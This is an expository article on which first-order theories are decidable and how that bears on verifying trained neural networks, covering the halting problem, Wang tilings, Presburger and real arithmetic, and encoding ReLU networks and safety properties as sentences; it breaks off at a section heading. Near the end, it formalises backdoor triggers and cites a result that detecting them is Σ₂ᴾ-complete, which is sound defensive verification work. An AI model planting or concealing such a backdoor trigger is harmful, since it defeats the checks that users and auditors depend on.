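# Decidable and undecidable first-order theories, and which properties of learned agents a machine can verify

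## First-order sentences, decision procedures and learned agents

Neural network verification means proving by computer that a trained network has a stated property. A network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, and training sets its internal constants, called weights. For example, a network might generate advice for a pilot on avoiding other aircraft, and the property might be that this advice never includes a turn towards a nearby aircraft. The goal is a program that takes a network and a property and always correctly determines whether the network has the property. Whether such a program can exist, and how long it would have to run, depends on the arithmetic inside the network and the logical form of the property. Logicians have studied this dependence since the early twentieth century by asking which theories are decidable.

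An annual competition tests tools that verify properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a specification and a timeout. The specification has a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs. A typical one requires the network to classify every picture within a small distance ε of a given picture of a handwritten digit as the same digit as the original. A tool earns 10 points if it proves the property or finds an input that violates it, gets no points if it answers "unknown" or runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

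### Sentences, structures and theories

First-order logic is a standard language for stating such properties exactly. Its formulas use relations such as < and functions such as +, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and two quantifiers, "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). "First-order" means that the quantifiers range over individual objects, such as numbers, and never over sets or functions of them. The variables in the formula x < y are free, so it is true or false only once they have values. A sentence is a formula with no free variables, so it is true or false as it stands.

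The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give two examples over the real numbers. The sentence ∀x ∀y (x < y → ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y)) means that a third number lies between any two different numbers. It is true because the midpoint always lies between them. Without the condition x < y, the sentence becomes ∀x ∀y ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y), which is false because, when x = 5 and y = 3, no number is above 5 and below 3.

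Whether a sentence is true depends on what its variables range over. A structure is a set of objects together with the relations and functions that the symbols stand for. The midpoint example is false in the structure of the integers, since no integer lies between 0 and 1. A sentence that is true in every structure is called valid, such as "if some x bears R to every y, then for every y some x bears R to it". A machine may be able to decide truth in one structure but not validity, or the reverse. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether any given first-order sentence is valid, but there is an algorithm that decides whether any given sentence about the real numbers with addition and order is true. Verification usually concerns truth in one structure, because the network's weights and inputs are numbers of a known kind.

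A theory is the set of first-order sentences true in a given structure, or in every structure of a given class. Logicians also use the word for everything that follows from a list of axioms. A fragment is a restricted set of sentences, such as those without multiplication or those in which every quantifier is a "there exists" at the front. Fragments matter in practice because a problem that no machine can solve for all sentences may be routine for the ones an engineer needs.

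### What it means to decide

A problem is decidable if some algorithm stops with the correct yes or no answer on every instance. When the instances are the sentences of a theory or fragment, such an algorithm is called a decision procedure. A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm stops on every yes instance but may run for ever on a no instance.

The standard undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program p eventually stops on a given input x or loops forever. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, presents it as the search for a perfect debugger. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it. Programs are finite texts, so each has a number, and a program can take another program's number as its input. If the debugger existed, someone could use it to write a program H that takes a number x, loops forever if program x stops on input x, and stops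 otherwise. Run on its own number, H would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is impossible, so the debugger cannot exist.

The halting problem is still semi-decidable, because one can run p on x and answer yes if it stops. Whether p runs forever on x is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could run both procedures side by side, and one of them would have to stop, making the halting problem decidable. Safety questions about software that runs without a time limit often have the same asymmetry. If the software will reach a forbidden state, watching it for long enough will reveal this, but no amount of watching can establish that it never will.

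All of this concerns infinite families of questions. Poonen points out that a single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was in this position until November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had proved it in 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. The program that prints "yes" had been correct all along, so the question was already decidable before the proof.

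Any finite family of yes-or-no questions is also decidable. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a paper on quantum physics, contains the argument. A family of ν questions has 2^ν possible lists of answers. For each list there is a program that looks up the answers in it, and one of these programs answers every question correctly.

An undecidability theorem shows that no single program gives the right answer for every system in some infinite class. It never shows that nobody can decide whether a particular network is safe. Someone may still prove the property for that network, and a program may still decide it for a narrower class. Any single yes-or-no question is trivially decidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, but printing the answer doesn't show that it is correct. A useful verifier therefore needs an argument that its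 method is correct for a whole class of inputs.

"Undecidable" also has a sense that applies to single statements, meaning neither provable nor refutable from a given set of axioms. Poonen distinguishes the two senses and then connects them. Suppose a family of questions is undecidable, and a program can list a set of axioms that prove only correct answers to them. If the axioms settled every question in the family, a program could decide any of them by generating the axioms' consequences until it found the answer. So the axioms must leave infinitely many of the questions open. This is about as close as an undecidability theorem comes to a result about individual systems, and it gives no reason to think that the question about a particular trained network is among those left open.

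### The cost of an answer

A decision procedure always stops, but it may take too long to be practical. Complexity theorists therefore classify decidable problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length n of the input. In verification, the input is a description of the network and the property. Polynomial growth stays below a fixed power of n, such as n³, while exponential growth resembles 2ⁿ.

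| Class | Which problems belong to it |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves them in polynomial time |
| NP | Every yes-answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time |
| co-NP | Every no-answer has such a certificate |
| Polynomial hierarchy | A fixed number of alternations between "exists" and "for all" over short strings, followed by a polynomial-time check; Σ₂ᴾ is "exists, then for all" |
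| PSPACE | Polynomial memory is enough, with no limit on time |
| NEXPTIME | Like NP, but the certificate and the time to check it may be exponential |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory is enough |

NP and co-NP are on the same level, and each class contains those on the levels above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

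Small changes to a verification problem can raise its complexity. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, studied networks that take one number between 0 and 1, and asked whether some input produces an output of a given kind. The problem is in P when each layer has one unit and NP-complete when each has four. Complexity also depends on the form of the property being checked. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classified monotonicity, the requirement that raising certain inputs never lowers the output, as co-NP-complete for a common type of network. Monotonicity must hold for all inputs, so a single pair of inputs that violates it proves that the network is not monotone. It is harder to determine whether a network has a backdoor, meaning that a trigger exists that makes it misbehave on all the inputs that carry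 the trigger. Wurm proved this problem Σ₂ᴾ-complete for triggers from a finite alphabet.

Whether P equals NP remains unsolved, as The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) noted in late November. Polynomial-time algorithms for NP-complete verification problems could therefore still exist, though nobody has found one. Theorists have proved that NEXPTIME is strictly larger than NP, so NEXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whatever the answer to P versus NP.

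*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that exact verification methods take exponential time in the worst case. A network with 300 units that can each be on or off has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, roughly 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid checking most combinations and can handle far more than 300 units, so the worst case is a poor guide to any particular network. However, networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

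### Networks, agents and verifiers

A feedforward network is a stack of layers with no feedback from later layers to earlier ones. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, computes Ax + b from its weights A and its constants b, applies an activation function to the result and passes the output to the next layer. A ReLU unit uses the activation function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU network consists of such units, though its output layer often has no activation function.

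One of Bollig's examples has two inputs and computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

For the inputs 3 and 5 the three terms are 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. The network computes the larger of its two inputs, and that claim is a first-order sentence that begins "for all x₁ and x₂". No number of test cases would prove it, but a line of algebra does, because max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) always equals x₂, and adding max(0, x₁ − x₂) to x₂ gives the larger input. Bollig then keeps the shape of the network and changes the weights to values closer to what training tends to produce. For the inputs (3, 2) the output is 3.049, and for (4, 9) it is 9.026. Both outputs are within 0.1 of the larger input, but for (4, 93) the output is 92.79, so a tester who generalized from the first two cases would be wrong.

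A learned agent is a system that uses a trained model to choose its actions. A simple example, from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, is a network that controls a car and has to keep a safe distance for some period of time. A language model that reads instructions, calls software tools and acts on the results is also a learned agent. A property of an agent usually concerns a sequence of actions and how the environment responds to them, so the sentence that expresses the property has to describe both the network and the environment.

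A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that fails, and complete if it certifies every property that holds. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "NP-complete". Neither property alone makes a verifier useful, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete. A verifier that is sound and complete, and that always stops, is a decision procedure.

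Many tools give up completeness for speed. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, describe the usual method, which encloses the network's output between linear upper and lower bounds. If everything between the bounds satisfies the property, so does the network. If not, the network may violate the property or the bounds may be too loose, so the tool returns "unknown". Other tools refine the bounds until they reach a verdict. Kaulen and colleagues' report describes one of these, PyRAT, as sound, and as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". A user with a deadline may therefore get "unknown" from a complete verifier as well. Another entrant, NNV, includes a method that scales better to large networks but offers only probabilistic guarantees, which are weaker than soundness.

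Anyone who wants to verify a property, or to judge someone else's claim to have verified one, can follow four steps in order. The first is to write the property as a sentence, including its assumptions about inputs and environment. The second is to identify the theory or fragment the sentence belongs to, based on the arithmetic it needs and the pattern of its quantifiers. The third is to choose a complete procedure if the network is small enough, or otherwise a sound one that may answer "unknown". The fourth is to check what the answer covers.

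Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, whereas a running network rounds at every step, so a borderline input can violate the property under exact arithmetic and satisfy it under rounding, or the reverse. The organisers of the 2026 competition therefore ran every claimed counterexample through one fixed version of the reference software. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not count the result as a refutation of another tool's proof.

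## Which theories a machine can decide, and how the others are shown undecidable

Whether a machine can decide a theory depends largely on which numbers its variables range over and which operations it allows. For example, allowing multiplication as well as addition makes the theory of the whole numbers undecidable, but leaves the theory of the real numbers decidable. Logicians have settled this for nearly all the number systems that verification uses.

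### Hilbert's decision problem

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an algorithm that determines whether any given first-order sentence is valid, meaning true in every structure. Logicians still call this problem by its German name, the Entscheidungsproblem. Such an algorithm would also determine whether a statement s follows from axioms A₁, …, Aₖ, because s follows from them exactly when the sentence "if A₁ and … and Aₖ, then s" is valid.

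*On consistency and existence in mathematics* (2020) reports that Hilbert appears to have expected a positive solution to the decision problem for first-order logic. In 1928, Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel solved the problem for a special class of sentences. In 1936, Church and Turing independently proved that no general solution exists. Turing's proof was a reduction, a computable translation of one problem into another. He translated questions about what a computing machine will eventually do into questions about validity, so an algorithm for validity would also have solved the halting problem.

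### A proof by tiling

A later proof uses Wang tiles, which are squares with a colour on each edge. *Medvedev logic is undecidable* (2026) represents each tile as four numbers, for the colours of its west, east, north and south edges. The tiling problem is to decide whether copies of the tiles in a given finite set W can fill the infinite plane. Each tile can be used any number of times but not rotated, and touching edges must have the same colour. The tile (1, 2, 3, 3) cannot fill the plane alone, because the tile to its right would need the colour 2 on its west edge. If W also contains (2, 1, 3, 3), the two tiles can alternate along each row and fill the plane.

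Hao Wang introduced the tiling problem and Robert Berger proved it undecidable, as *Undecidability in Relevant Logic* (2026) recounts. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) outlines why. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. One can design tiles so that each row represents the tape at one moment and the row above represents it one step later. If the machine halts, no tile fits above the last row, so the tiling can continue forever only if the machine runs forever. This argument requires the first row to represent an empty tape. Berger's theorem holds without fixing any row, and its proof is much harder.

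The next step is to write a sentence that is true in some structure exactly when W can tile the plane. *Tiling problems and complexity of logics (extended version)* (2023) uses a relation H(x, y) for "y is to the right of x", a relation V(x, y) for "y is above x", and one predicate for each tile, which is true of the places that hold that tile. For the two tiles above, let A(x) mean that x holds (1, 2, 3, 3) and B(x) that x holds (2, 1, 3, 3). The sentence, φ, joins four conditions with "and":

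1. Every place has a right neighbour and an upper neighbour: ∀x ∃y H(x, y) ∧ ∀x ∃y V(x, y).
2. Neighbours close up into squares: ∀x ∀y ∀z ∀w (H(x, y) ∧ V(x, z) ∧ H(z, w) → V(y, w)).
3. Every place holds exactly one tile: ∀x ((A(x) ∨ B(x)) ∧ ¬(A(x) ∧ B(x))).
4. Touching edges match. Horizontally this is ∀x ∀y (H(x, y) → (A(x) ∧ B(y)) ∨ (B(x) ∧ A(y))), and V has a similar condition.

If W tiles the plane, the places of the tiled plane form a structure in which φ is true. Conversely, suppose φ is true in some structure. Moving repeatedly from any element to a right neighbour gives an endless row. An upper neighbour of the starting element begins a second row, built the same way, and by condition 2 each element of the second row is above the matching element of the first. Repeating this produces a tiled quarter of the plane, which contains tiled squares of every size. Infinitely many of those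 squares have the same tile at the centre, infinitely many of these have the same 3 × 3 block around it, and so on. Together, these growing blocks tile the whole plane.

So the negation of φ is valid exactly when W cannot tile the plane. A program can construct φ from any tile set, so a decision procedure for validity would solve the tiling problem, which Berger proved no algorithm can do. *Tiling problems and complexity of logics* derives undecidability even for sentences with only one binary relation symbol and three variables.

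### What a search for proofs can settle

Validity is still semi-decidable. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 states that every valid first-order sentence has a formal proof from a fixed set of rules. A program can list all formal proofs, shortest first, and stop when it finds one for the given sentence. If the sentence is not valid, the search may never end.

The same asymmetry holds for tiles. If W cannot tile the plane, then for some n it cannot tile an n × n square, and a program that tries every arrangement on larger and larger squares will eventually reach that n and stop. If W can tile the plane, the program runs forever. An automated theorem prover for full first-order logic has the same limitation. It can eventually confirm any valid sentence, but if it hasn't confirmed a sentence after a week, that is no evidence that the sentence is invalid.

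### Finite structures of unknown size

Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a given first-order sentence is true in every finite structure. Considering only finite structures, on the grounds that every computer is finite, therefore does not avoid undecidability.

The sentence φ can also be used to prove this theorem. A periodic tiling repeats one rectangle of tiles forever. Whether W has a periodic tiling is semi-decidable, since a program can try every rectangle, but *Medvedev logic is undecidable* states that it is not decidable. Joining such a rectangle's left edge to its right edge and its top to its bottom gives a finite structure in which φ is true. Conversely, in a finite structure where φ is true, repeatedly moving right or repeatedly moving up eventually leads back to an earlier element, and from then on the tiling repeats. So φ is true in some finite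 structure exactly when W has a periodic tiling, which no algorithm can determine.

Restricting attention to finite structures reverses the asymmetry. A program can find any counterexample by trying structures of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, but no system of proof rules can prove every sentence that is true in all finite structures. If one could, running a search for proofs alongside the search for counterexamples would decide whether any given sentence is true in all finite structures, which no program can do.

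A known limit on the size of the structures makes the problem decidable, because a program can check every structure up to that size. But the number of structures grows quickly with size. There are 2¹⁰⁰ binary relations on ten elements, roughly 10³⁰. An engineer gains a decision procedure by assuming that a system has at most ten parts, but not by assuming only that it has finitely many.

### Interpreting arithmetic in another theory

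Arithmetic is another source of undecidability besides tilings. Karimov, Nieuwveld and Ouaknine (2026) recount in *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* that, by Gödel's work, no algorithm decides the first-order theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. With both operations, a single number can encode a finite list of numbers, and the complete record of a halting computation is such a list. We can therefore write "There exists a number that encodes a halting run of program p" as a sentence of arithmetic, and a procedure that decided all such sentences would solve the halting problem.

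In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof of the stronger result that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. This settled the tenth problem on Hilbert's 1900 list. Sun (2026), in *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, notes that the result holds even for equations in ten unknowns.

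*Undecidable Theories*, a 1953 book by Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson, showed how to use this one theory to prove others undecidable. Suppose the formulas of another theory can define a copy of the whole numbers, with addition and multiplication on it. Then a program can translate any sentence of arithmetic into that theory, and logicians call this translation an interpretation. The program restricts "for all" and "there exists" to the copy and replaces + and × with their definitions. The translated sentence is true exactly when the original is, so an algorithm that decided the second theory would also decide arithmetic.

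The theory of the whole numbers with addition and a predicate for "is a perfect square" is undecidable, because multiplication can be defined in it. The gap between x² and the next square is 2x + 1, so y = x² exactly when y and y + 2x + 1 are both squares with no square between them. Once squaring is defined, z = xy exactly when (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2z. Julius Richard Büchi proved the theory undecidable in 1960. Karimov and colleagues report that Xiao recently strengthened the result by showing that no algorithm can solve systems of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be perfect squares.

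The classic example of an interpretation is Julia Robinson's definition of the integers inside the rational numbers, from 1949. Let φ(a, b, k) now stand for the condition that rational numbers x, y and z exist with

2 + abk² + bz² = x² + ay².

Her definition of "n is an integer" is

∀a ∀b ((φ(a, b, 0) ∧ ∀k (φ(a, b, k) → φ(a, b, k + 1))) → φ(a, b, n)).

For each a and b, the part before the last arrow means that 0 meets the condition and that k + 1 meets it whenever k does. By induction, every whole number then meets it, and so do the negative integers, because k occurs only as k². Any fraction that is not an integer has to fail the condition for some a and b. For a = 1 and b = 3, the equation has a rational solution exactly when the denominator of k, in lowest terms, is divisible by neither 2 nor 3. Here 0 meets the condition, and adding 1 never changes a denominator, but 1/2 and 5/3 fail,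 so the formula excludes them. Robinson used the theory of quadratic forms to find, for every prime, values of a and b that exclude the fractions whose denominators it divides.

Her definition makes the theory of the rationals with addition and multiplication undecidable, but it uses both "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers, so it left open whether a machine can decide if a single polynomial equation has a rational solution. In 2016, Jochen Koenigsmann gave a definition that uses only "for all" quantifiers, and *Q∖Z is diophantine over Q with 7 unknowns* (2026) reduced the number of quantifiers to seven. It follows that even the set of true sentences with nine "for all" quantifiers followed by seven "there exists" quantifiers is undecidable.

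An unreleased OpenAI model then proved that the problem for single equations is undecidable. The proof appears in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the model's results. Sun showed that 48 unknowns are enough. OpenAI's proof did not define the integers with "there exists" quantifiers alone. In *Why should Z be Diophantine in Q?*, Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) give such a definition, assuming three conjectures in number theory, and trace the central strategy to Thanases Pheidas. They also cite two AI-generated papers of 5 November 2026 that define the integers this way without the conjectures.

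### Presburger arithmetic and quantifier elimination

The theory of the whole numbers with addition and order is decidable if multiplication is left out. *Tarski's influence on computer science* recounts that Tarski suggested to a student, Mojżesz Presburger, that he find a decision procedure for it. Presburger published one in 1929, and the theory is called Presburger arithmetic.

His method was quantifier elimination. The procedure takes an innermost formula "there exists x such that …" and replaces it with an equivalent formula that does not contain x. Over the real numbers, for example, ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y) is equivalent to x < y, because whenever x < y, their midpoint can serve as z. The procedure treats "for all x" as "there is no x such that not …". Once it has removed every quantifier from a sentence, only statements without variables remain, such as 0 < 3, and a program can check them.

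Eliminating quantifiers over the whole numbers requires a larger language. The formula ∃x (2x = y), where 2x is short for x + x, means that y is even. No quantifier-free formula built from addition, order and constants can express this. Such a formula would combine comparisons like 3y < 20, each of which is either true for all large y or false for all large y, so the same would hold for the combination. But even and odd numbers keep alternating, however large y gets. Presburger therefore needed a divisibility predicate for each of the numbers 2, 3, 4 and so on. The formula ∃x (2x = y) then becomes 2 | y, which means "2 divides y".

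With these predicates, elimination always succeeds. Take ∃x (y < 3x ∧ 3x < z), which means that some multiple of 3 lies between y and z. The smallest multiple of 3 above y is y + 1, y + 2 or y + 3, so the formula is equivalent to

(3 | y + 1 ∧ y + 1 < z) ∨ (3 | y + 2 ∧ y + 2 < z) ∨ (3 | y + 3 ∧ y + 3 < z).

The same method works for a complete sentence. In ∀y ∃x (2x = y ∨ 2x = y + 1), eliminating x leaves ∀y (2 | y ∨ 2 | y + 1). Whether the formula in brackets is true depends only on whether y is even or odd, so checking y = 0 and y = 1 is enough. It is true for both, so the sentence is true.

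These examples also suggest why the procedure is slow. One divisibility condition with the number 3 produced three cases, and conditions with 2, 3, 5 and 7 together can produce 210. Each elimination works on the longer formula left by the one before. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that no method can avoid such growth. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for all large n, every decision procedure takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n. If c were 1/10, a sentence of 100 symbols could need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, more than 10³⁰⁸. The bound holds even for procedures that may guess. *One-Parametric Presburger Arithmetic has Quantifier Elimination* (2025) cites Derek Oppen's 1978 upper bound, which is triply exponential.

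The sentences that cause this have many alternations between "for all" and "there exists". *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014) states that fixing the number of alternations lowers the complexity by roughly one exponential. Fixing the number of variables as well lowers it to the polynomial hierarchy. Deciding sentences with only "there exists" quantifiers is in NP. The well-known claim that removing one block of "there exists" quantifiers must lengthen a formula doubly exponentially was too pessimistic. *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* (2024) found that the claim came from a misreading of earlier results, including Fischer and Rabin's.

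Martin Davis programmed a computer to run Presburger's procedure in 1954, twenty years before anyone knew the lower bound. *Tarski's influence on computer science* remarks that he might not have tried if he had known it, but also that such bounds reveal little about relatively short statements. Most sentences that engineers write are short in the sense that matters here, because they have few quantifier alternations.

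Presburger arithmetic remains decidable when extended with a predicate for the powers of 2 or with one for the powers of 3. With both predicates it is undecidable, as Philipp Hieronymi and Christian Schulz recently proved. Karimov and colleagues explain that this could not have been proved by interpretation, because the two predicates do not define multiplication. Hieronymi and Schulz instead used the position of the second-highest 1 in the binary forms of successive powers of 3. After some terms are discarded, any finite list of numbers appears somewhere in the sequence of these positions, including a list that records a halting computation. For this theory, sentences with only "there exists" quantifiers are decidable and those with the pattern "exists, for all, exists" are undecidable, but it is not known whether those with the pattern "exists, for all" are decidable.

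The whole numbers with multiplication but without addition or order also have a decidable theory, called Skolem arithmetic. Combining addition and multiplication makes the theory undecidable.

### Why the real numbers tolerate multiplication

Tarski proved that the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order allow quantifier elimination, so their theory is decidable. For example, the formula ∃y (y² = x) is equivalent to x ≥ 0 over the reals. By contrast, over the integers it means that x is a perfect square, and over the rationals its truth depends on every prime factor of x. The real numbers have no gaps where a solution could be missing, so whether an equation has a solution depends on the signs of polynomials, not on prime factors.

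Quantifier elimination also explains why Julia Robinson's technique fails for the real numbers. After quantifier elimination, any condition on a single real number x is a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in x. A non-zero polynomial has finitely many roots, so the numbers that meet the condition form finitely many intervals and isolated points. The integers are infinitely many isolated points, so no formula can define them. Robinson's formula, applied to the reals, is true of every number. Tarski's procedure proves that the theory is decidable; the failure of one technique would not be enough, as the example of the powers of 2 and 3 shows.

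Deciding a statement over the real numbers can help verify one over the integers. Suppose a property requires a polynomial inequality to hold for all integers x₁, …, xₙ. No algorithm decides every property of this form, but an algorithm can decide whether the same inequality holds for all real numbers. If it does, it also holds for all integers, because every integer is a real number. A failure over the reals is inconclusive, since the inequality may fail only at non-integer values. The real-number test is therefore a sound but incomplete verifier for the integer problem.

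Adding functions other than polynomials to the reals can again change whether their theory is decidable. Adding the sine function makes it undecidable, because sine is zero exactly at the multiples of π, which can be used to define the integers. With the exponential function instead, the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture about exponentials is true, as Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) recount in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. In *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still treat the conjecture as unproved.

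### Placing a sentence

The theory a sentence about numbers belongs to depends on what its variables range over and which operations connect them. Multiplying a variable by a constant counts as addition, since 3x is x + x + x, so only products of two variables need a theory with multiplication. If the variables are machine words of a fixed length, such as 32 bits, the sentence belongs to the theory of fixed-width bit-vectors. This theory is decidable because each variable has finitely many values and their number is known in advance.

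The complexity bounds in the table are for the worst case. Fischer and Rabin also proved the lower bound for real addition, and Jeanne Ferrante and Charles Rackoff found an upper bound of the same kind in 1975. The rationals with addition and order satisfy the same sentences as the reals. Michael Ben-Or, Dexter Kozen and John Reif proved the upper bound for reals with multiplication in 1986. Gergely Kovásznai, Andreas Fröhlich and Armin Biere showed in 2012 that the complexity of bit-vector problems depends on how one writes the width, because a width of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write but describes a very long word.

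| Numbers and operations | Status | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, + | Decidable | At least doubly exponential time, at most triply exponential | Presburger; Fischer and Rabin; Oppen |
| Whole numbers, + and × | Undecidable, even for single equations | None: no procedure exists | Karimov and colleagues |
| Rationals, + | Decidable | At least exponential time, at most exponential memory | Fischer and Rabin; Ferrante and Rackoff |
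| Rationals, + and × | Undecidable, even for single equations | None: no procedure exists | Julia Robinson; Sun |
| Reals, + | Decidable | Same as for the rationals with + | Fischer and Rabin; Ferrante and Rackoff |
| Reals, + and × | Decidable | At least exponential time, at most exponential memory | Berarducci and Gallinaro; Ben-Or, Kozen and Reif |
| Reals, +, × and exponential | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true | No known bound | Berarducci and Gallinaro |
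| Reals, +, × and sine | Undecidable | None: no procedure exists | Interpretation of the integers through the zeros of sine |
| Fixed-width bit-vectors | Decidable | Without quantifiers, NP-complete, or NEXPTIME-complete if the input gives widths in binary | Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere |

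## Writing a safety property as a first-order sentence

A ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, so almost everything it computes is addition. The exception is the activation function max(0, z), which "and" and "or" can describe. A unit that receives z outputs h exactly when

(z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ h = z).

Statements about ReLU networks belong to linear real arithmetic, the theory of the real numbers with addition, order and rational constants, which is decidable.

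### From a network to a formula

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

For the inputs 1 and ½, each hidden unit outputs ½, so y is 1. A formula F(x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂, y) describes every such calculation by joining three conditions with "and":

1. (x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (x₁ − x₂ > 0 ∧ h₁ = x₁ − x₂)
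2. (x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0 ∧ h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1)
3. y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the output must never exceed 3/2. As a sentence, this is

∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∀h₁ ∀h₂ ∀y ((0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 ∧ F(x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂, y)) → y ≤ 3/2).

Wurm proves that the same translation works for any network whose activation functions consist of finitely many straight pieces with rational coefficients. Such functions include step functions and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. Each unit adds one condition, so the formula's length grows in proportion to the network's size.

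The variables for the hidden units keep the formula short. A formula with only x₁, x₂ and y might have to list every combination of on and off units, and the list can double in length with each added unit. The extra variables also add no alternation of quantifiers. Because the inputs determine h₁, "for all h₁ that fit the formula" and "for some h₁ that fits the formula" mean the same thing, so h₁ can take the same quantifier as the inputs it depends on.

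Verification tools search for a counterexample, so they work on the negation of the sentence, that some inputs between 0 and 1 give y > 3/2. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines VNN-LIB, the language in which users put such queries to many tools. A query lists conditions without quantifiers, and the tool determines whether some choice of inputs satisfies all of them. The answer "unsatisfiable" therefore means that the property holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that users must write the negation themselves. It also gives a robustness property for images that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the first version of the language. Version 2.0 allows several copies of a network in one query, which helps with properties that compare two inputs, but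 it still cannot express "there exists … such that for all …".

### Common properties and their prefixes

N(x) denotes the network's output on input x. The most common kind of property has the form ∀x (A(x) → B(N(x))), meaning that every input that satisfies A gives an output that satisfies B. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a network that advises an aircraft about a nearby one. It takes five measurements, such as distance and angles, and either recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right or reports "clear of conflict". Its engineers wrote nine properties for it. The third is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never reports "clear of conflict".

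Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one fixed input x̂:

∀x (‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε → ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ δ).

The bars stand for a measure of distance. In the example network, the output at (½, ½) is 0, and moving each input by up to 0.1 can raise it to 0.2, so the network is robust at that point for δ = 0.2 but not for δ = 0.1. For a classifier, the conclusion is usually that the class (the position of the largest output) stays the same.

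The choice of distance affects the size of the formula and whether it is linear. If distance means the largest change in any single input, two linear inequalities per input are enough. If it means the sum of all the changes, the obvious formula needs 2ⁿ inequalities for n inputs, one for each choice of signs. Bollig avoids this by adding a variable for the size of each change. Ordinary Euclidean distance involves squares, so a formula that uses it is not linear.

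Some properties compare two runs of the same network:

- Monotonicity in input i: ∀x ∀x′ (xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and the other inputs are equal → N(x) ≤ N(x′)). Wurm notes that regulators require this of some credit and insurance scores, which must not fall when a risk factor rises. The example network is monotone in x₁ but not in x₂. With x₁ = ½, raising x₂ from 0 to ½ lowers y from ½ to 0.
- Counterfactual fairness: ∀x (N(x) and N(x*) have the same class), where x* is x with a protected attribute switched.
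- Non-interference: ∀x ∀x′ (the public inputs are equal → N(x) = N(x′)). The output may not depend on the secret inputs at all.

These sentences use only "for all". A backdoor requires both quantifiers. If τ is a small patch of pixels, a backdoor for class j exists when

∃τ ∀x (the network assigns x, with τ pasted over it, to class j).

The order of the quantifiers matters. A sentence of the form ∀x ∃τ can state that for every input x, some small change τ alters its class, though different inputs may need different changes. An auditor uses the same order to compare the outputs for two populations, such as people who were in the training data and people who were not. The outputs are within δ of each other if, for every x in one population, some x′ in the other satisfies ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ δ, and the same holds with the populations exchanged.

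### Reading the complexity off the prefix

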